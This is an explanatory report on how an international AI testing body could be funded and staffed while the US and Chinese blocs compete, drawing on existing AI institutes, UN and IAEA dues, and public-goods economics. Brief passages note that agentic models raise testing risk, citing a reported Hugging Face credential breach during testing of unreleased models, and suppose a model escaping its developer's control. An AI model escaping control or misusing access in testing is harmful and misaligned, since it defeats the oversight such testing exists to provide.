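# Funding and Membership of International AI Safety Bodies When Their Members Split into Rival Camps

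## What an international AI testing body would do, and the bodies that exist now

An international AI testing body would let several governments examine advanced AI models together. It would employ or borrow specialists, run the models on computers it owned or rented, and report to its member states on what the models can do and what harm they might cause. Several governments and the United Nations want such a body, but nobody has built one as of December 2026.

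The main difficulty is settling who would pay and who would belong. States are increasingly forming blocs, groups that coordinate their AI policy and treat membership of a rival group as disloyal. One has formed around the United States and another around China, and many countries want to deal with both. A testing body inside one bloc would probably never see the other's models before release. A body that spanned both would need rivals to contribute to a shared budget and give each other's experts access to software that they guard as a national asset. Most of the evidence comes from older international organisations that have faced versions of this problem. It applies imperfectly to AI, because private companies own the most advanced models and release new ones every few months.

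### How testers evaluate a model

Developers train an AI model on enormous amounts of data rather than programming each ability, so they and others test it to find out what it has learned. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. The British and American government institutes look particularly for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

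Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would let an unskilled person break into a power company's systems. The testers first turn this worry into a question that a test can answer, and choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with agreed scoring. They then decide how much computing the model may use on each task, which tools it may use, and how many attempts it gets. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed within ten, so two laboratories with different settings can report different levels of danger for the same model. The next step is elicitation, in which the testers rework their instructions and tools until they think they have seen the best the model can do. Finally, they read the logs, because a failure sometimes comes from a fault in the test rather than in the model. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the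 UK's AI Security Institute, outlines guidance that a group of government institutes completed in 2026 and that includes most of these steps.

Three of the institutes have written about what the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute argues for testing a model together with the software around it, in settings that resemble real use, and for combining fixed scoring rules with judgements by people and other AI models. Canada's wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. Those questions could help an attacker, and if they leak into training data, later models can score well from memory. The French institute assumes that testing resources are scarce. It advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to run tests that need few resources before deciding whether more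 demanding ones are worthwhile.

Testing has become riskier as well as harder, since many models now act on their own over long tasks. At a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists, one unnamed participant pointed to a recent breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A shared laboratory would need secure, isolated computers from its first day, and somebody would be liable if a model escaped.

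### Why governments might share the work, and what it costs

The clearest official figures come from Britain. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

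Ten countries that split £66 million equally would pay £6.6 million each, which is trivial for Japan or France but a serious expense for Kenya. The figure also understates the real cost, because the British institute uses computers that the state was building anyway. An international body would have to buy computing time or persuade a member to lend it. Members would also have to keep paying for new tests, because those that are hard for this year's models will soon be too easy. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months.

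The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. CAISI relies heavily on companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order in June set up a separate, voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect, and foreign governments that hoped to share in American access would have to find out which office holds it.

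Saving money is only one reason to share testing. Few people can design a sound test for a dangerous ability, and AI companies compete for them. Computing power is even scarcer outside the United States and China. The UN panel put the American share of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75%, and China's at about 15%. Institutes that agree on settings and scoring can also compare their results.

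The argument for joint testing most relevant to rivalry is that both sides would be more likely to trust the results. If an American institute announced that a Chinese model was dangerous, officials in Beijing would suspect a trade motive, and officials in Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese finding about an American model. A finding signed by testers from both countries would be much harder to dismiss. But joint testing requires the kind of access that rivals are least willing to give each other.

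It is also unclear whether most governments would put testing first. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help in acquiring AI skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A testing body that offered poorer members only reports on American and Chinese models might struggle to collect contributions from them.

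### What members could pool, and in what form they could pay

Pooled evaluation resources are the testers, computing power, test material and model access that members share to examine AI models. In the most limited form of sharing, members agree on written guidance and run joint exercises, in which each institute tests the same model in its own laboratory and they compare results. Mutual recognition goes further, with each member accepting test results from other members' laboratories so a developer need not repeat the same test in every country. Members could also keep a common stock of secret test questions, or lend staff and computing time to one another. The fullest form is a common laboratory with its own staff and computers and a budget that the members vote on.

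Interest in pooling extends beyond Western governments. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool evaluation capacity and benchmarking resources. It launched the initiative at a summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology.

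An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes under an agreed scale, usually based on the size of its economy. Overdue fees are called arrears. A voluntary contribution is money that a state or other donor chooses to give and may stop giving without breaking an obligation. It is earmarked if the body may spend it only on a purpose the donor names. A replenishment is a fundraising round in which donors together pledge money for several years. In-kind contributions are staff, equipment, computing time or services given instead of money.

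For AI testing, in-kind contributions could easily be worth more than the cash, because computing is expensive. Model access fits none of these categories well, because companies grant it, under agreements such as those CAISI and AISI have signed. A government that does not control its companies cannot hand over their models the way it would pay a fee.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

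Four bodies come up regularly in discussions of international AI governance. None is a pooled testing laboratory, and only the Network focuses mainly on testing.

| Body | Members | Legal form | Task | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 10, including the US, the UK and the EU; not China | Informal cooperation among government institutes | Shared methods for testing advanced AI | Each member funds its own institute |
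| WAICO | 38 signatories in August 2026; about 50 members by Pakistan's account | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty | Cooperation, standards, access to AI | Not stated at the founding |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after June 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Supply chains for chips, minerals and AI | The US funds its first projects |
| UN AI panel | 40 individual experts | Panel under a General Assembly resolution | Yearly scientific report | The UN, with help from donors |

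The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of the group's long-term priorities. It does not mention a treaty, a common fund or shared premises. Members have run joint tests, and after a meeting in Seoul in 2026 they planned further guidance, particularly on AI agents. The arrangement is cheap and easy to leave, and it gives no member a claim on another's staff or computers.

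China is not in the Network, but it has a counterpart. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. At the time of that paper, the association did not test models itself, but several of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the academy behind the July 2026 pooling initiative. The quality of their testing was sometimes hard for outsiders to judge. A joint exercise between the Network and Chinese testers would therefore have plausible participants on both sides, even if no Chinese office matches the British institute.

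WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, has the formal standing that the Network lacks. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. The document's only reference to funding is the phrase "joint contribution", which is part of a diplomatic formula and doesn't specify what members will owe.

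The 29 included no G7 country and no EU state, as The Business Times' *Waico* noted. Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Tanzania, Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August the total was 38, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told his country's senate in October that about 50 countries had joined and that the first board meeting would probably be in mid-December, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. Dar's number is higher than any other reported, and may include countries that joined after the founding group closed.

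A state that signs an agreement is not usually bound by it, and would not normally owe dues, until it has also accepted the agreement under its own law. China was the first of the 38 founding members to do this, in early November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's decree of acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published by the Russian business site Клерк.ру. The number of countries that will owe WAICO dues could therefore stay well below the number that have signed.

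*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a regional association of communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source software. Testing is not among them, but WAICO's objectives include promoting safe and trustworthy AI, so a testing unit could be added later. Members' early demands have been for other things. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at a first WAICO meeting, held in Beijing by mid-November, Iranian officials called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries and proposed a department for AI ethics. Some participants in the July policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments, though they were speaking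 only a week after the signing.

Pax Silica is a grouping on supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals and AI, and its work does not involve examining AI models. It does different things from WAICO, though commentators often present it as the American answer to that body. The US State Department has coordinated it since December 2025, and its founding text is a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The US government provides the money through a Pax Fund, drawn from an existing semiconductor programme, which is to support three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first project will track shipments through Panama's ports and customs.

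Pax Silica also matters to a testing body because it makes membership a test of loyalty. Kazakhstan joined it in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Washington has since drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they cannot belong to both camps. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to advanced American models, after the US government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The same uncertainty applies to whether they would be allowed to test those models.

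The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest political base. The General Assembly created it with resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members, who serve until February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and sit as experts rather than delegates of states. The panel assesses existing evidence in a yearly report, so it depends on whatever test results companies and national institutes choose to publish. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise its evidence. Their restraint probably helps the panel keep American, Chinese and other readers.

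### Direct contacts between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have also begun talks on AI. On 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the talks, which are part of the two countries' trade consultations. The two governments differ on when the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry counts a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American side, which calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, scheduled the opening round for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls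 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

In November Bessent said that the United States and China would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This step is modest, but it is the most interesting one for a future testing body. Methods are the easiest thing to share, since a government can explain how it tests models without revealing its results or giving anyone access to the models. The same month China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States looks unlikely to accept, since President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen a few days later that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

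According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Competition over hardware continued, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese testers on the staff of an international laboratory would need much the same kind of remote access.

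## Why members pay too little, and what rivalry adds

If an international testing body finds a dangerous ability in a new model and the developer fixes the problem before release, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing towards the test. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) defines a public good as one that either cannot feasibly be withheld from non-payers or can be extended to one more beneficiary while taking little or nothing away from the others.

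AI testing fits the definition only partly. A body could show its reports only to paying members, but when a developer fixes or withholds a dangerous model, non-members are safer too. Countries without an AI industry also have a stake, because a few serious incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to deny everyone a technology's benefits, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how shared safety tempts people to free-ride, that is, to rely on other people's safety spending without adding to it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how useful the concept is for advanced AI and looked for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

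### Why a common interest does not raise enough money

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed that a group may not pay for something even if all its members would gain from it. Each member compares its own cost with its own share of the gain, and ignores what its payment does for everyone else. In a large group each share is so small that nobody pays without compulsion or some separate reward. This is why states tax their citizens, but no authority can tax states in the same way.

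Small groups do somewhat better, because one member may gain enough to pay by itself. But that member pays much less than the group as a whole would want, and the others add little or nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgement by the word.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO and the United Nations. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The United Nations, which charges its members by quota, is a closer parallel to a testing body. Among 97 UN members in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay their quotas more fully, with a correlation of 0.40. Both correlations are moderate, so the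 size of a member's economy explains only part of the variation in what members pay.

The pattern was different for NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, where smaller members gave a larger share of their national income than big ones did. Members had agreed in advance what percentage each would pay of any addition. A country that pays 5% of every addition gets a dollar's worth of depot for five cents, so it has much less reason to hold back. The agreed percentages may not be the whole explanation, however, because the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

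A rich member who instead gives money to other contributors may not raise the total. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, found that a small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves the total unchanged, because those who receive money give more and those who lose it give less by the same amount. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that this holds only while the same people keep contributing. Their review also cites work showing that with many potential contributors, only the richest one gives anything.

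### A worked example

In this invented example, twelve states fund a testing body with a total budget of G million dollars a year. Member i pays g_i million dollars and receives a benefit of b_i·ln(G), so its net gain is b_i·ln(G) − g_i. Here b_i measures how much the member values testing, and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, so the first few tests matter most. State A has b = 40, state B has b = 30, and ten smaller states have b = 5 each.

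When the budget is G, an extra dollar raises a member's benefit by b_i/G dollars, so paying it is worthwhile only while the budget is below b_i. Another dollar brings A two dollars of benefit when the budget is 20 but only one when it is 40, so A stops paying at 40. At that budget, another dollar would bring B only 75 cents and a smaller state 12.5 cents, so they pay nothing. No other outcome would last, since A would add money to any budget below 40 and whoever was paying would cut back from any budget above it. Voluntary contributions therefore total 40, all from A.

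The best budget for the group is much higher, at $120 million. The twelve values of b add up to 120, so an extra dollar is worth 120/G to the members together, which is more than a dollar until G reaches 120. At a budget of $40 million, the last dollar produces three dollars of benefit across the group, but A counts only the one dollar it receives. The missing $80 million would have produced about $132 million in benefits, so the members forgo a net gain of roughly $52 million a year.

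Modest compulsory fees would not raise the budget. If the twelve agreed on fees totalling 20, A would top them up by 20 and stop, and the budget would still be 40. Sharing the cost of every extra dollar in proportion to b works much better, as Olson's theory implies. A would then pay a third of each dollar, B a quarter, and each smaller state a twenty-fourth. All twelve would want a budget of 120, and A would pay the same 40 as before for three times as much testing. This arrangement is hard to enforce, because a small state that withheld its 5 would lose only about 0.2 in benefits, unless others had made their pledges conditional on its payment.

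### What changes when the two largest members are rivals

Now suppose A and B each count the other's gain as partly their own loss. Shared tests help A secure its models, but they help B do the same. A therefore subtracts k times B's b from its own b, and B subtracts k times A's, so A's weight becomes 40 − 30k and B's becomes 30 − 40k. When k is 0, neither cares how the other fares, and when k is 1, each counts a dollar of benefit to its rival as a dollar lost.

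| k | A's weight | B's weight | Budget raised voluntarily | Best total, using these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 85 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 50 |

With k = 0.5, A stops paying at 25, and nobody else values testing enough to add to that. With k = 1, A stops at 10. B's weight is now negative, so B feels worse off with every dollar anyone spends and might stay a member only to slow the work down. The last column shows that the rivals' hostility explains only part of the shortfall. Even if their resentment counts in full, the group would do best with a budget of 50, five times the 10 it raises.

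The ten smaller states are not part of the rivalry, but they lose most of the testing they were getting free. They also become more dependent on A. If A stopped paying, B would keep the budget at 30 when k = 0 but let it fall to 10 when k = 0.5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that elections often disrupt safety policies because new leaders put competitiveness ahead of cooperation. A body that relies on one country for its funding is exposed to this risk at each of that country's elections.

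Nobody knows what k would be for real governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that some countries treat AI as a resource for strategic competition and use export controls and technological blockades to put their own security ahead of common goods. That suggests k is above zero.

### How far to trust the example

Under this formula, one state pays for everything because the benefit is logarithmic and each extra dollar is an equal burden. Varian notes in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that payoffs of this type always produce this extreme free riding. In reality, a state that has already paid a great deal becomes more reluctant to pay, while states that got their testing free are in effect richer and may contribute something. This effect was important for defence because defence took a large part of national income. A budget like the British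 institute's £66 million is far too small to make the United States noticeably poorer, so among large states a single payer may be more realistic for AI testing than it was for NATO.

Diplomatic pressure could spread the cost a little. Looking back on the alliance study, Zeckhauser observed that the biggest member can push its partners to contribute, and that appeals to fairness work better when the sums are small. The sums here would be small, which could help such appeals work, but a government in A's position might not bother to apply pressure over so little money.

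The example also leaves out prestige and influence. A state may pay in order to host the laboratory, place its own experts on the staff or help choose what to test. If A also got 20 cents' worth of such advantages from each dollar, it would pay until the budget reached 50. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from private benefits like these that some disagreement among allies can increase what they spend. Rivalry might do the same for a testing body. With k = 0.5, A would again pay up to 50 if each dollar bought 50 cents' worth of influence, perhaps because it feared leaving that influence to B. But a body whose largest donor is openly buying influence would have trouble persuading the other side to believe its findings, and producing findings that both sides believe was a main reason for testing jointly.

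Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that b and k stay fixed as AI becomes more dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that rivals do cooperate on risks that no country can manage alone, such as criminals using a technology across borders. A leading country may give away a safety technique if this lowers its own risk and reveals nothing sensitive. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice to the 1955 appeal in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear weapons. Governments, which set national budgets, can become frightened too. If fear doubled every member's b while k stayed at 0.5, A's weight would be 50, and the rivals would have a larger budget than they had as friends.

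Fear could also make the rivalry worse. A test of how well a model can attack a network measures both how dangerous the model is and how useful it might be to a government in a war. If b doubled and k rose to 1, A's weight would be only 20. Whether fear has this effect probably depends on the risk. Both governments would want to know about a model that escapes its developer's control, but if a model were good at espionage, each would like to keep it to itself.

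### When the total is not what counts

So far the example has added the payments together, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not depend on the sum. For some, only the best single effort matters, as when several teams search for one cure. For others, the weakest effort decides the result, as with a chain or a sea wall. He found that underpayment is worse for best-effort goods than for goods that depend on the sum, because one success is enough for everybody and all but one member can do nothing. It is milder for weakest-effort goods, because a member that slacks immediately reduces its own protection as well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games, taking turns to choose, and the results strongly supported this ranking.

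AI testing involves all of these. The number of models that a body can examine depends on its total staff and computing time, as in the worked example. Inventing a good test depends on the best single effort, because one capable institute can do it for everyone. Members with weaker institutes will be tempted to wait for the British or American one to publish. Secrecy depends on the weakest member, because a leak from one laboratory spoils the secret questions for all. Mutual recognition has a similar problem, since a developer could take its model to the least strict laboratory and present the result everywhere else.

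Rich members have a selfish reason to pay for better security in a poor member's laboratory, because their secrets are only as safe as that laboratory. Varian showed that when participants differ in their cost of effort, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest participant. A new member that receives the secret questions may therefore leave the body worse off, even if it brings money.

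A hostile member is a harder case. Varian also modelled an attacker who works to make a system fail. The attacker gives up if the gain isn't worth the effort, but otherwise the defender must always make its maximum effort. With k = 1, state B has a motive of this kind, and membership might give it the means to act on it.

### How many states an agreement can hold

Since voluntary giving falls short, states might sign a treaty that commits them to give more. No court can force a state to keep that commitment or stop it from leaving, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed two models of such treaties and concluded that when many countries share the problem, a treaty can do little to improve on the outcome without one.

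A study by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a version of his model with ten identical countries that can each reduce pollution. Without a treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 3,800 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. If two countries sign, each gets 4,000 and each outsider gets 4,600. A third can join without loss, because it would get 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. That treaty achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

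The figure of three members depends on the formula. The FAO study lists other versions in which the treaty has no members, two members or, in some circumstances, every country as a member. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) solves one version exactly and finds two, three or four members whenever there are more than four countries. Barrett (1999) himself argued that the number varies with the problem, and that three countries can be too many in one case while 200 are few enough in another. He argued that treaties with around 200 members last only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

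Other economists have looked for ways to make treaties larger. One is to let countries react to defection over many years, which allows harsher punishment. In one such case, the FAO study found that full cooperation could hold among as many as 67 countries, provided they cared almost as much about the future as about the present. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that differences between countries do not make stable groups larger and can break up a group that would otherwise have lasted. Linking a treaty to trade is more promising. In *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks*, the same three economists (2018) found that it makes the treaty both larger and more effective. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and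 legitimacy.

A treaty with few members could pay for AI testing more easily than it could control pollution. Three countries cannot stop climate change, but Britain already funds a substantial AI testing institute alone, so three rich states could easily pay for a shared laboratory. They would find it harder to get other countries to trust it, particularly if all three belonged to one bloc.

In the invented example, rivalry affects which states might sign. If A and B alone signed a pact, they would aim for a budget of 70 at k = 0 and 35 at k = 0.5. At k = 1 their weights cancel out, and they have no reason to fund anything together. The ten smaller states would then do better to form their own group. If each paid 5, the budget would be 50, and each would be about $3 million a year better off than if it relied on A's 10. But any one of them could gain a further $4.5 million by dropping out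 while the other nine kept paying, which is the problem Barrett described.

Such a group would need to offer its members something that outsiders could not get. Early test results might be enough, if members could keep them confidential. Advanced chips and access to the best models would be far more attractive, but the United States and China control most of these. They are more likely to use them to reward loyalty to their own bloc than to hold together a body that includes their rival.

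## Membership dues and what happens when large members withhold them

International bodies usually rely on assessed contributions to keep members from waiting for one another to pay. Each state owes a fixed percentage of the budget the members approve, so it cannot reduce its share because others give more. But no court can force a government to pay. In 2026 the United States and China, the two largest contributors to the United Nations, both paid late, and the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that they were about to run out of cash.

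### From national income to a bill

Many UN agencies adapt the scale that the General Assembly sets every three years for the UN's regular budget, which covers its permanent staff and offices. The calculation starts with gross national income, the total that a country's residents earn in a year. According to the UN's *Committee on Contributions*, the Assembly averages this income over three and six years so that one boom or recession does not sharply change a country's dues. The Assembly uses market exchange rates unless they would badly distort the result.

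Poorer countries then get two discounts. One lets them subtract an allowance for repaying foreign debt. The other is for low income per head, and equals 80% of the percentage by which a country falls below the world average. A country 40% below the average therefore gets 32% off. If it had 10% of the world's income, its share of the dues would drop from 10% to 6.8%, and richer countries would pay the difference. China has a huge economy but a modest income per head, and this discount has lowered its dues in the past, as GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* explains.

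Finally, the Assembly limits each member's share. A budget paper from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, lists a minimum of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%, or 0.01% for the least developed countries. Only the United States reaches the 22% ceiling, and the other members cover what it would otherwise owe. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22%, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The American share is about $759 million and the smallest is about $34,500.

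If an AI testing body with the British institute's £66 million budget used these percentages, the United States would owe about £14.5 million, China £13.2 million and the smallest members £660 each. The body could also charge different percentages for different activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, budgets for inspections separately from its other work. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposes about €172 million for inspections in 2026 and €267 million for everything else. For decades most members, mainly developing countries, got a discount on the inspection part, and a smaller group made up the difference. The agency began phasing out the discount in 2006, and the last group of countries now pays 88% of its normal rate. An AI body could similarly charge rich members for most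 of the testing and have all members share the cost of training and infrastructure, which governments ranked above safety before the Geneva dialogue.

### Late payment, and a rule that made it worse

UN members have 30 days to pay their dues after the bills go out, which made 8 February the deadline in 2026. The UN's *Committee on Contributions* (2026) lists 55 of the 193 members as having paid in full by then. By 1 October, 143 had paid in full.

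Most members pay eventually. At a briefing in May, UN officials reported that 106 had already paid in full, the highest number for that time of year in two decades. But they expected to collect only 91.1% of the year's dues, because two countries together owe 42% of the budget.

Until this summer, a UN rule made the shortfall grow each year that a member withheld its dues. Suppose a body has a budget of 100, and a member that owes 20 doesn't pay. The body collects and spends 80. Under the old rule, it had to treat the missing 20 as unspent money and deduct it from all members' next bills, which then totaled 80. If the same member again withheld its fifth, the body would collect 64, and the year after that about 51, even though the members had approved 100 each time. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, warned that the UN might have to return $1.3 billion in 2027, according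 to a UN account of the debate.

The General Assembly dropped the rule around the start of July 2026 (Onmanorama, 2026). The change prevented a future loss but brought in no new cash, and officials still feared that the UN would be broke by the end of August, according to *UN risks going broke by August end* (Louis, 2026). A new organisation could avoid this problem by returning only money it has received.

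### What the United States and China paid in 2026

The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and about $160 million early in 2026, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. In May the UN put the American debt at $2.04 billion for the regular budget, $2.2 billion for peacekeeping and $44 million for international tribunals. Washington says it owes much less. On 4 August the State Department notified Congress of a $725 million payment, as The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026) reported.

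The money arrived on 15 September, a few days after another $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. Even so, at the end of September the United States owed $4.26 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping together, slightly more than the $4.24 billion it had owed in May. Its regular-budget debt had fallen to $1.31 billion, but its peacekeeping debt had risen to $2.95 billion, probably because a new peacekeeping year began in July.

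Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from American law. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%. The gap is small each year but accumulates. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* gives a rate of 26.94% and a budget of $6.1 billion for 2023 to 2024, so the cap left about $118 million unpaid that year.

China leaves the UN short of cash for months at a time, while the United States does so for years. China owed the regular budget $429 million in May and about $455 million in August, and finished paying on 1 September. The Straits Times reports a payment of $641.4 million on that day, but this is more than China owed in August. The figure is probably China's whole bill for 2026, of which only the last instalment was paid that day.

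Other governments also pay late at times. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that by 31 August the United States had paid the UN's food agency nothing for 2026 and still owed money from earlier years. China had paid most of its dues. Britain, like the United States, had paid nothing for 2026, although it told the UN's budget committee that it pays in full within 30 days. Germany and France still owed most or all of the part of their dues payable in euros.

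### The nuclear agency's cash crisis

People who propose an international body for AI often point to the IAEA because it sends technical experts to check on a dangerous technology. Its roughly 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year. IAEA members, like UN members, have 30 days to pay their dues.

In May 2026 the EU told the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget committee that the rise in unpaid dues was unprecedented (EU, 2026). Members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount charged for 2025. The agency had spent 99.8% of its regular budget that year, so it had little money left over. In June its head, Rafael Grossi, told the governing board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for 2026, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International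 Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The crisis was still going on when the members met in Vienna in September.

Reports conflict on how much money was at stake. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, wrote that the United States and China account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million. A summary attached to the same column in The Korea Times gives $250 million as the entire budget. But the IAEA proposed dues of €377.9 million plus $61.1 million for 2026, or about $496 million at $1.15 to the euro. The two countries' 45% of that would be about $223 million, so the $250 million is their share, rounded up.

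Tilemann was chief of staff to two former heads of the agency, and he and Carlson call the late payments bullying. They do not mention any demand that Washington or Beijing attached to its IAEA dues, so the motive is uncertain. They also blame the main Western contributors for pressing UN agencies since the 1980s to keep their budgets flat, at first in real terms and later in nominal terms, which meant that inflation cut the budgets every year. The agency came to rely more on voluntary contributions and was less able to cope when dues arrived late.

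An AI laboratory would be at least as vulnerable to late payment. It would owe salaries and computing bills every month, and its specialists could easily find work at AI companies if their pay stopped. New models would also keep coming out, so a test it postponed for six months might no longer be worth running.

### Whether losing the vote makes members pay

Article 19 of the UN Charter takes away a state's vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the total it owed for the previous two years. The Assembly can make an exception if the state could not help falling behind. The IAEA has almost the same rule.

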